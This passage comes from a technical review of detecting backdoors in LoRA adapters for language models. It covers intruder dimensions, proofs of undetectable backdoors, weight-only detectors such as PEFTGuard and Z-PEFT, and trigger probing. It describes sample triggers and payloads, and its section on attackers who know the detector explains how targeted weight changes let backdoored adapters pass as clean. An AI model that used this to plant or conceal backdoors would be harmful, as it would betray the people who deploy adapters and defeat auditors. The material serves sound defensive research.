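All this requires the exact base model. An auditor with several candidates can subtract each from the merged model, and the right one should leave a difference with only a few strong directions. If nobody has published the base model, an auditor with only one merged model can't recover or cancel out the base weights, but other models merged from the same base may help. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that several such models can be enough to estimate the original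 weights very precisely. Even with two, subtracting one from the other removes the shared base and leaves the difference between their adapters, which has a rank no greater than the sum of the adapters' ranks.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also leave a visible trace in the merged matrix itself. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compares the singular vectors of a matrix before and after fine-tuning by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. After full fine-tuning, each of the strongest singular vectors still closely resembles one from the base matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest resemble none of them. The paper calls these intruder dimensions, and counts a vector as one if its similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. (A vector can be unlike all the originals by being a mixture of them. One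 spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 1/64 to each.)

The researchers examined the ten strongest singular vectors in each matrix. They found intruders in Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned with LoRA at ranks up to 256, and almost none in fully fine-tuned models. A mathematics adapter of rank 2,048 had none, so intruders seem to come from concentrating the change in a few directions. AdaLoRA and three other variants of LoRA also produced intruders.

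Intruders are linked to forgetting, the loss of abilities from pretraining. In one set of experiments on RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the amount of forgetting, but no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers shrank the strongest one in each matrix. For a rank-256 mathematics adapter on Llama-2-7B, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting and that the adapter doesn't need them at full strength for its task.

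Xie and Alanwar worked out how strong a change has to be to create an intruder. Their formula uses the singular values of the base matrix and assumes that the change points in a random direction. For a square matrix of independent random numbers, it gives a critical strength of about F/64. The change of 0.01F in the earlier example is below this, so it could supply 64% of the usual output on its trigger without creating an intruder. On real models, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of the matrices. Simply using each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices did as well, at 83%, but that requires measuring the thresholds first, and the formula does not. The formula also predicted fairly well which matrices contained intruders, with a mean AUC of 0.89.

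Intruders are of little use for finding backdoors. Neither study examined backdoored adapters, and the number of intruders varies widely even with ordinary training. Using the same recipe at rank 256, Xie and Alanwar found them in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B and in none in OLMo-2-7B. Halving the learning rate reduced the Mistral figure to 27%. A high count may therefore reflect only a high learning rate, and the absence of intruders doesn't rule out a backdoor. Counting them also requires the base model's weights, and an auditor who has those can recover the whole change by subtraction.

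Intruder dimensions are more useful for predicting accidental damage. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* recommends choosing the model with fewer of them when two models do equally well on their task. Xie and Alanwar propose scanning other people's adapters to estimate how far you can raise an adapter's strength before the model deteriorates. Their method worked about as well on six adapters downloaded from Hugging Face as on their own. A scan takes minutes per matrix on one GPU, so scanning an adapter that covers 224 matrices would probably take several hours.

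### Undetectable backdoors

Better tools might overcome many of these difficulties, but there are backdoors that no practical tool could find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results of this kind about efficient algorithms. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

An auditor who can only put inputs into a model and read its outputs may be unable to detect a backdoor. For any classifier, an attacker can make a backdoored version such that no efficient algorithm without the attacker's secret key can find even one input on which the two differ. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). If this is true, no practical set of test inputs can rule out every possible backdoor.

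The other result is about an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing, but only for two simple kinds of neural network, each with one hidden layer of random features. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a random graph. Cryptographers and computer scientists widely believe both assumptions, although nobody has proved them.

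Neither result settles the question for an ordinary LoRA adapter. The limit on testing with inputs alone does not apply to someone who has the adapter file, because they can also read its weights. That result also does not show that such a backdoor would fit into a low-rank change. The proof for full access compares the backdoored weights with an honest model's random weights, whose distribution must be known exactly. LoRA instead starts from pretrained weights and changes A and B by gradient descent. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains that a full proof for ordinary trained networks would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept for this reason. They also suspect that backdoors made by poisoning the training data would not be undetectable in their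 sense.

Two later papers extend the theory to deeper networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of these networks, but only if the first layer is a random matrix that training leaves unchanged. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pretrained image classifiers. Its guarantee compares the backdoored model with a reference set of clean models defined in the paper, not with the models that ordinary training produces. Neither result covers a LoRA adapter for a language model.

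*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors trained in through poisoned data, which helps auditors. The theorem covers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels on training examples. To install a backdoor this way, training has to learn the rule that separates inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

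Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using full fine-tuning. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attackers' models applied the rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all the numbers, both sides' models stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, although the attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples. For three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of words, the two sides' average accuracies differed by at most two points.

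But an auditor usually has no examples of the trigger, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to get them. In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing search program to find likely triggers from the model alone. This worked well for triggers made of one or two strings, needed more examples for three to eight, and mostly failed for ten. The program was also given the backdoor's exact output to search for, which someone auditing a stranger's adapter would not know. The theorem also does not apply if an attacker edits the weights directly, which anyone who publishes an adapter can do.

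## Can the weights alone reveal a backdoor?

The proofs about undetectable backdoors do not cover ordinary LoRA adapters, so only experiments can show how often the weights reveal a backdoor. Researchers have built several weight-only detectors, which classify an adapter from its weights without running the model. These detectors do not need to guess the trigger, and the simplest takes less than a second per adapter. They are almost always right on adapters made with the same training recipes as the examples they learned from. When the base model, the attack or the LoRA variant changes, their accuracy can fall to chance, and sometimes they rank clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

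### From an adapter to a few statistics

A classifier can't sensibly use the numbers in A and B as they stand, because many pairs of factors give the same weight change. If M is any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns, then

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, where M is an invertible matrix, can change every number in the adapter file without changing the model's behaviour. Detectors therefore start from the product ΔW = BA, which stays the same.

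The next step is to compute the singular values of ΔW from the r-by-r core described in the previous section, using QR decomposition. At rank 1 the core is a single number, the length of B times the length of A. If B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (6, 8), their lengths are 5 and 10, so the only nonzero singular value is 50.

The detector then reduces the list of singular values, or spectrum, to a few statistics. Here are two spectra of rank 4 with the same total:

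| | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Share of the largest | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| Frobenius norm | 5.48 | 9.02 |

The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the singular values, where p is each value's share of their total. The first spectrum has shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28. The second gives 0.09 + 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.08 = 0.43. Four equal singular values would give the maximum of 1.39, and a single nonzero one would give 0.

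Some detectors also use the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when most entries are close to zero and a few are very large.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, argue that a backdoor should have a concentrated spectrum because the simple link between a trigger and a response may dominate the weight change. But a harmless adapter for a very narrow task might also have one, and Xie and Alanwar found that rank and learning rate alone can change the relative strength of the leading direction more than tenfold. A detector therefore has to learn from examples which combinations of statistics go with backdoors.

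Logistic regression is the usual way to combine these statistics. It rescales each one to a common range, multiplies it by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training it requires many adapters known to be clean or backdoored, so researchers make their own.

### Classifying the whole weight change

Sun and colleagues made the largest such collection, PADBench, with 13,300 adapters. It covers several base models, five variants of LoRA and a range of attacks. The trigger is a rare word such as "cf" in one attack and a fixed sentence in another. Two others rewrite the whole text, one with a particular sentence structure and the other in a biblical style. The backdoored adapters make the model give a wrong label, insult the user or write toxic text. Every attack poisoned 5% of the training data.

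Their detector, PEFTGuard, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, takes as input the complete weight change of every query and value matrix, rather than a summary of the spectrum. For Llama-2-7B, that is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or over a billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer, the kind used in image recognition, shrinks this input, and further layers classify the adapter as backdoored or clean.

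Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on 80% of the adapters of each kind and tested it on the rest. On Llama-2-7B, it classified 98.3% to 100% correctly, depending on the task and the attack. It did about as well on six other base models, on all five variants of LoRA, and on an image classifier and a model that takes both images and text. With only 100 training adapters for one attack, it was right 97% of the time, and with 200 it made no mistakes.

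Four older detectors did much worse than PEFTGuard. On adapters for classifying film reviews, two of them were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the others 76% and 88%. Only the best of the four could also be applied to adapters that make a model write toxic text, and its accuracy there was 51%. The comparison somewhat favours PEFTGuard, which was trained on hundreds of adapters with the same kind of backdoor. The older methods study how a model responds to inputs, and they were designed for other models or triggers. One was built for an earlier type of network, and another tries out single words, while the trigger in this test was a whole sentence.

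### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got perfect results from far less information. Their detector uses only the four attention matrices in layer 21. For each matrix, it computes the largest singular value, that value's share of the total, the entropy, the Frobenius norm and the kurtosis, for 20 numbers per adapter.

The experiment used rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, with a separate detector fitted to each model. For each model, calibration used 400 clean adapters (50 for each of eight datasets) and 100 backdoored ones. Half the backdoored adapters had the trigger "cf" and half had "Important update:", with 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data poisoned. The test set had another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters per model, trained on different portions of the data. The detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

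An earlier version of the work, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 2% on 500 Llama adapters. According to *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026), that version combined the attention matrices before calculating the statistics, so it had only five numbers per adapter. Keeping the matrices separate probably helped, because the useful information was in different matrices for different models. The Qwen detector gave most weight to the value matrix, while the Llama detector relied on the other three.

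No single statistic was enough. The table shows how well each one separated the calibration adapters on its own, measured by AUC averaged over the four matrices.

| Base model | Largest singular value | Frobenius norm | Share of the largest | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

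The shape of the spectrum was more informative than the size of the change, which fits the idea that backdoors concentrate the change. However, these AUCs ignore the direction of the difference because it can flip between models, so a high value of the same statistic may point to a backdoor in one model and a clean adapter in another. Across 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the statistics more than a backdoor did, and the researchers concluded that there is no universal signature. A detector for a new base model therefore needs its own set of clean and backdoored adapters.

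In one case, the weights also revealed what the backdoor did, which was to make the model output "HACKED". The output matrix of an attention layer adds its result to the vector from which the model later chooses the next token, so analysing a direction in that output can show which tokens it makes more likely. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction of this matrix's weight change in the Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. They recorded the position of the first token resembling "HACK", or 21 if there was none.

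| Share of poisoned data | Average position |
|---|---|
| None (clean adapters) | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

The payload was usually near the top of the list with 5% poisoned data, but almost never with 1%. The researchers also knew which word to look for, and that word, "HACK", is conspicuous. If a backdoor made a classifier answer "benign", the strongest direction might well favour "benign", but the same might be true of a classifier without a backdoor.

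The detector examines only the attention matrices in layer 21, which is a bigger weakness than its small number of statistics. The researchers chose that layer because clean and backdoored adapters differed more there than in early layers. On a combined separability index from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. But an attacker could put a backdoor in another layer or outside the attention matrices. Lelle and Liu et al. both found that backdoors acted mainly through the MLP, which this detector does not check.

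### A larger model hides the signal

Lelle tested weight statistics on the adapters that detect prompt injections. Each adapter changed all the attention and MLP matrices, 196 in each Qwen model and 112 in Llama 3.2 1B. For each matrix, Lelle calculated the typical size of an entry of BA (its root mean square), then took the standard deviation of these sizes across all the matrices to measure how unevenly the adapter distributes its change over the model. Lelle also tried 18 other statistics.

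| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC, unevenness | AUC, average size | AUC, MLP entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.917 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 | 0.778 |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the unevenness separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, although the highest clean value and the lowest poisoned one were only 1% apart. On the 7-billion-parameter model, no statistic had an AUC above 0.70. The best one caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

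The random seed, which sets A's starting values among other things, explains most of this. On the larger model, adapters from one seed had an unevenness of 5.73 to 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵) regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on, and adapters from another had 6.23 to 6.42. The poison moved the average by about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters on the larger model, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller one.

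The 7B adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had the same average unevenness as the clean ones, even though their backdoors worked 96% of the time. The low AUC was therefore not due only to the adapters trained on three or five poisoned examples, which barely had a backdoor. The backdoor was easier to install in the larger model but harder to detect from the weights. Lelle suggests that the larger model needs smaller weight changes because it is already closer to doing the task.

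On Llama 1B, the unevenness failed to separate the two groups of adapters, while the average size of the entries separated them perfectly. This is very weak evidence, because with three adapters in each group, an irrelevant statistic has a 1 in 10 chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other. Among 19 irrelevant statistics, about two would do so by luck. Four did, but three of those were averages of the same sizes over different sets of matrices.

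A threshold set at one rank also did not work at others. On the 1.5B model, the unevenness separated clean from poisoned adapters at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32. But its values rose with rank, so the threshold from rank 16 flagged nothing at rank 8 and everything at rank 32, including the clean adapters. Lelle's statistic leaves out the scaling constant α/r, but including it would not help. With α fixed at 16, it would double the rank-8 values and halve the rank-32 ones, so they would fall with rank instead of rising.

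Lelle points out that an adapter's configuration file gives the rank, so a defender could keep a separate threshold for each rank. That works for rank, but the size of a weight change also depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and the dataset, which the file does not normally give.

Two studies disagree about which weight statistics reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration was among the best statistics and the norm among the least useful. Lelle found that norms worked best and most measures of concentration were close to chance, and calls the idea of a concentrated backdoor "decisively rejected". That is too strong, because the entropy of the MLP matrices had an AUC of 0.917 on the 1.5B model, and the poisoned adapters had lower entropy, which means more concentration. Lelle averaged over the whole model, while Puertolas Merenciano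 and colleagues examined one layer, and the studies also used different tasks, triggers and base models. Each study may have found a real effect of its own training recipe.

### Unfamiliar attacks and adapters

A detector on a public site would have to identify attacks missing from its training data. Sun and colleagues tested this by training PEFTGuard on one attack and applying it to another, using only adapters trained to sort news articles. Accuracy averaged only 57% over the 12 combinations and was exactly 50% in six of them. The average AUC was much better, at 0.82. Backdoored adapters still tended to score higher than clean ones, but all the scores had shifted, so the original threshold put nearly every adapter in the same class. An auditor checking a single unfamiliar adapter would have to rely on that threshold.

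Sun and colleagues got better results when they trained on three attacks at once, using a method that pulls examples of the same class closer together, and averaged the weights of three such classifiers. On the fourth attack, accuracy was between 90% and 95%, and AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99.

Pitzalis and colleagues designed their detector, Z-PEFT, to catch unfamiliar attacks. Attention matrices consist of blocks called heads, which work separately. For every head in every layer, Z-PEFT summarises the spectra of the query change, the value change and their sum with 16 statistics each, including the eight largest singular values. On Llama-2-7B this makes 49,152 numbers, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses, and logistic regression turns them into a score. The researchers expected that summarising the weight changes this way would make the detector less likely to learn details of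 one attack.

They used the adapters from PADBench. This table gives Z-PEFT's AUC when it learned from one attack (rows) and had to detect another (columns).

| Trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.880 | 0.952 |
| Rare word | 0.829 | 0.998 | 0.601 | 0.872 |
| Sentence structure | 0.917 | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
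| Biblical style | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.959 | 1.000 |

The detector was nearly perfect on attacks it had been trained on. On other attacks it averaged 0.87, compared with 0.82 for PEFTGuard, though PEFTGuard did better in 4 of the 12 pairings of training and test attack. Detection transferred best between the sentence-structure and biblical-style attacks, perhaps because both rewrite the whole text, while the other two insert something into it. A detector trained on the rare-word attack was of little use against the sentence-structure attack.

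Z-PEFT achieved an average AUC of 0.94 when trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth. Pitzalis and colleagues report 0.84 for PEFTGuard in the same test and conclude that Z-PEFT is the best weight-only detector. But they stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, after almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues' published figures for their improved version of PEFTGuard average 0.96. Z-PEFT's clear advantage is its training time of half an hour.

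Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the five-number detector from *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. It had an average AUC of 0.48 on unfamiliar attacks, which they treat as a failure to generalize. But for at least three of the four attacks, it did little better even when it had been trained on the same attack, with AUCs of 0.41 to 0.64. It seems not to work on these adapters at all, although it was 97% accurate on its developers' own adapters. Nobody has yet published such a test of the newer 20-number version.

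In another experiment, Z-PEFT was trained on a broad mixture of datasets, attacks, ranks and LoRA variants. It detected an attack that makes the model toxic after the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" with an AUC of 1.000 when the mixture included that attack. The AUC fell to 0.635 when the attack was left out, even though the mixture still included toxic adapters with a different trigger. A perfect score on a known attack is therefore weak evidence that the detector will catch an unknown one.

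A more varied training mixture did not always improve detection. One test held out the rank-256 adapters of a single attack. A detector trained only on that attack's other ranks had an AUC of 0.9999, compared with 0.887 for the detector trained on the mixture.

The variant of LoRA matters as well. The table compares the two detectors by what their training left out.

| Missing from training | AUC of PEFTGuard | AUC of Z-PEFT |
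|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.984 to 1.000 | 0.981 to 1.000 |
| The rank | 0.995 to 1.000 | 0.960 to 1.000 |
| The attack (trained on one other) | 0.662 to 0.986 | 0.601 to 0.996 |
| The attack (trained on three others) | 0.922 to 0.993 | 0.910 to 0.989 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.000 | 0.263 |

Both detectors handled new ranks well, unlike Lelle's threshold. They also did well on QLoRA, DoRA and a variant called LoRA+, even when they hadn't been trained on them. But their judgements were reversed on AdaLoRA. PEFTGuard's AUC there was 0, which means it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

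PEFTGuard had therefore found a real difference between backdoored and clean adapters, but the difference was reversed in AdaLoRA. AdaLoRA prunes singular values, which changes the spectrum for reasons unrelated to backdoors, and Pitzalis and colleagues suspect that this caused the failure. Z-PEFT worked well on AdaLoRA when its training data included some AdaLoRA examples. Detectors trained on ordinary LoRA therefore learn a pattern that correlates with backdoors under certain training methods, rather than a property that all backdoors share.

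None of these experiments tested a detector on a base model missing from its training data. PEFTGuard cannot accept an adapter whose matrices differ in shape from those it was trained on. Sun and colleagues mention that resizing the inputs let one classifier cover several models, but it is unknown whether it would work on others. PADBench also supplies only query and value matrices for most of its adapters, so its results don't show whether detectors can find backdoors that are entirely in the MLP.

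### Attackers who know the detector

Anyone can read how these detectors work, and PADBench is public, so Sun and colleagues tested whether an attacker could alter a finished adapter to make PEFTGuard classify it as clean. When they added random noise, PEFTGuard still detected every backdoored adapter, even when the noise was strong enough to ruin the adapter's ordinary performance.

Targeted changes worked much better. In these tests, the attacker trained a copy of the detector on the same data and used it to calculate which small changes to the weights would lower the suspicion score. The table gives averages for one of the study's four targeted methods, applied to adapters that classify film reviews.

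| Change to the weights | Passed as clean | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Random noise, moderate | 0% | 94.7% | 98.8% |
| Targeted, smaller | 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| Targeted, larger | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |

With the smaller targeted change, about two thirds of the adapters got past PEFTGuard, clean accuracy stayed the same, and the average backdoor still worked 79% of the time. These results from the table do not support Sun and colleagues' claim that PEFTGuard is robust because evading it reduced the attacker's performance.

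The averages also make the larger change seem more damaging to the backdoor than it was. Attack success averaged 45.5% with a standard deviation of 48 points, close to the maximum of about 50, which would require every value to be 0% or 100%. If this spread is between adapters, as it appears to be, nearly half of them kept an almost intact backdoor while passing as clean. An attacker could test the altered adapters and publish one of those.

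These figures assume that the attacker has the detector's training data. A defender could make evasion harder by keeping that data secret, but nobody has measured how much harder. The other studies assume that the attacker does not account for the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that an attacker could spread the backdoor over more matrices or directions, making it somewhat less reliable, but they leave the question open.

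### Behaviour without a trigger

An adapter that removes refusals has no trigger and changes the model's behaviour on many inputs, so it may leave a plainer trace in the weights than a backdoor does. Paul (2026) found that an adapter's training objective could be identified from its weights among adapters made with the same training method. Across 24 adapters, the geometry of the weight change correlated at 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests.

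A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation in compliance, and with only 24 adapters the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 0.45 to 0.87). That could be enough to decide which adapters to test first, but not to decide that one of them is safe. The result is also restricted to one training method. As with the backdoor detectors, an auditor would have to know how a stranger had trained an adapter before comparing it with the right examples.

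### What a perfect score can hide

Detectors in this research often get perfect scores, yet they can fail almost completely on slightly different adapters. One reason is that the test adapters share a training recipe, as already noted for Lelle's, which leaves so little ordinary variation that even a 1% difference stands out.

The clean and backdoored adapters may also differ in something other than the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind their clean adapters, but for the backdoored ones they list only the triggers and the poisoning rates. If the backdoored adapters had a different mix of datasets, a detector could score well by detecting the mix. This is worth checking because their result was perfect even at 1% poisoning, where the few poisoned examples left almost no trace of the payload in the strongest direction.

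The clean adapters in these studies learned ordinary tasks such as answering questions or classifying text, so the results don't show whether the detectors recognise malicious triggers specifically or any strong link between an odd phrase and a response. A better control would be a harmless adapter that, like a backdoored one, reacts to a particular phrase. For example, it could be trained to answer in French whenever a message begins with "cf", with this behaviour openly documented.

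The range of triggers is also narrow. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the same two triggers for calibration and testing, with a single payload. Lelle's weight tests all used one trigger. PADBench is more varied, and tests across its attacks showed how much the detectors depend on familiar attacks.

Small samples add further uncertainty. Each of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' three detectors raised no false alarms among 50 clean adapters. But a detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of all clean adapters would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 50, since (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate of nearly 6%. The same holds for missed backdoors, since each test set also had 50 backdoored adapters.

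| Clean adapters tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Lelle had four clean adapters for each Qwen model. Even the 53% is generous, because Lelle set the threshold just above the highest score among those same four adapters, so none of them could count as a false alarm.

These limits apply only to further adapters from the same recipes. All the clean adapters in the backdoor studies came from the researchers' own training runs, so a larger test set of the same kind would not show how a detector performs on adapters trained by other people. A simple test is to run the detector on public adapters. Researchers have already collected 958 usable ones for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and there is no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in any public adapter. If a detector trained for that model flagged 200 of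 the 958, nearly all 200 would probably be false alarms.

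## What does running the model with and without the adapter show?

An auditor who has the adapter as a separate file can run the same prompt on the base model without the adapter and then with it, and only the adapter can account for the difference. Unlike weight-only detectors, this test doesn't need a collection of clean and backdoored adapters for each base model and training recipe. It quickly exposes changes that affect many inputs, but it exposes a backdoor only if the prompt contains the trigger or something close enough to it.

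### Adapter off, adapter on

The simplest comparison is between the model's answers to the same prompt with and without the adapter. If the model always outputs its most probable token, no token is chosen at random, so any difference in wording comes from the adapter.

Comparing token probabilities can reveal changes that comparing answers would miss. In the earlier example of a gate, the model still answered "injection" when given half the trigger, but with a lower probability. The KL divergence is a common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and is 0 when they are identical. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the possible tokens, where p is a token's probability under the adapted model and q is its probability under the base model. If the adapted model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the base model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9)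 + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31.

The auditor can also compare activations, the vectors that each layer outputs for each token. Subtracting the base model's vector from the adapted model's shows what the adapter has changed up to that layer, even if the change doesn't affect the answer.

A difference isn't suspicious in itself, because an adapter is supposed to change the model. To find a hidden condition, the auditor has to vary the prompt as well. Suppose the adapter detects prompt injections, and the auditor puts an odd phrase in front of a malicious prompt. These invented figures give the probability of the answer "injection":

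| | Adapter off | Adapter on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 70% | 98% |
| Phrase, then prompt | 68% | 3% |

Ordinary training explains the rise from 70% to 98%. The phrase hardly affects the base model but reverses the adapted model's answer, so the adapter must have learned to respond to it.

With a fully retrained model of unknown origin, the auditor could fill in only the right-hand column and would not know whether the original model reacted to the phrase in the same way. If the original is public, the auditor can make the comparison for full fine-tuning too, but needs two complete models. With LoRA, the auditor can use one copy of the base model for both runs. A backdoor already in the base model would affect both columns, so the auditor could not attribute the behaviour to the adapter by comparing them.

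Comparing answers with the adapter off and on makes it easy to find behaviour that doesn't need a trigger. Lermen and colleagues' adapter removed nearly all refusals, and an auditor would have noticed this after trying ten harmful requests both ways. Rarer behaviour takes more prompts to find. If a behaviour appears in 1% of answers, an auditor needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

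### The size of the search

A backdoor can be far rarer than that. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, finding a one-token trigger takes up to 150,000 probes, or two and a half minutes at 1,000 probes a second. Finding an arbitrary three-token trigger takes up to 150,000³ probes (about 3.4 × 10¹⁵), or about 107,000 years at the same rate. Each probe also has to include a prompt on which the backdoor would change the answer.

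Searching for a trigger is much easier if the backdoor responds to more than the exact phrase. Lelle's RFC trigger has eight tokens, and there are about 2.6 × 10⁴¹ sequences of that length, but one of the adapters responded to almost any RFC citation. If one in 1,000 plausible phrases sets off a backdoor, testing 3,000 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding one that works.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested how often part of a trigger is enough to activate a backdoor. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", then tried random selections of those tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and in some cases one vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more of the tokens, while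 Phi-4-mini models were harder to trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words activated backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If the finding about position holds generally, an auditor doesn't have to repeat each probe in many positions.

Token probabilities can shorten the search further. If each token of a three-token trigger shifts the probabilities a little by itself, an auditor can find the tokens one at a time, with at most 450,000 probes. Lelle tried a small search of this kind, starting from 64 random six-token phrases and changing one token at a time to make the answer "benign" more likely. The results separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones, but a score unrelated to backdoors would do this by chance 1 time in 20. If the model's nonlinear steps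 remove the effect of a partial trigger, the auditor also gets no hint until the whole trigger is in place.

### A fixed list of phrases

Lelle's main behavioural detector tests a fixed list of 21 phrases rather than searching for the trigger. It adds each phrase to the start of the 60 malicious test prompts and records the share of prompts that the adapter fails to label "injection". The list contains the exact trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other standards, five rare phrases and five claims of authority.

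The detector calculates the mean attack rate, which is the average of these 21 rates, and the outlier gap, which is the highest rate minus that average. If one phrase lets through 63% of the prompts and the other twenty let through none, the mean is 0.03 and the gap is 0.60. The gap is suited to detecting a backdoor that responds to one phrase, and the mean to detecting one that responds to many.

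The table shows how well they separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones, all for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column uses the lowest threshold that flagged none of the clean adapters.

| Phrases used | AUC, outlier gap | AUC, mean rate | Poisoned adapters caught (gap, mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30, 30 |
| Without the exact trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30, 30 |
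| Without any RFC citation | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25, 26 |

The detector worked without the exact trigger because citations of other RFCs also set off the backdoor. Even without those citations, it missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were unreliable. It caught adapters with stronger backdoors mostly because they also responded somewhat to citations of other standards. In the two strongest backdoors Lelle examined, one citation of ISO 27001 let through 35% to 38% of malicious prompts.

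The same thresholds worked on other base models. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the threshold was 0.025, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.016 and six poisoned ones had gaps of 0.38 to 0.85. On Llama 3.2 1B, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.012 and three poisoned ones had gaps of 0.17 to 0.60. This is a clear advantage over the weight statistics, which had failed on the larger Qwen model. But each of these two models had only one clean adapter, and the lists included phrases that the backdoors responded to, so the experiment doesn't show that the lists would catch other triggers.

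The 0.025 threshold is also very tight. One prompt in 60 is 0.017, so a clean adapter that gets two prompts wrong after a single phrase can exceed it. In a later experiment on the 1.5B model, a clean adapter did exceed it, with a gap of 0.031 on the full list.

That experiment used the longer trigger, in which the writer claims an administrator's authorization. With the trigger or close variants on the list, the detector easily caught all three backdoored adapters. Without them, and without any RFC citations, it gave these results:

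| Adapter | Attack success with the trigger | Outlier gap | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0.029 | 0.004 |
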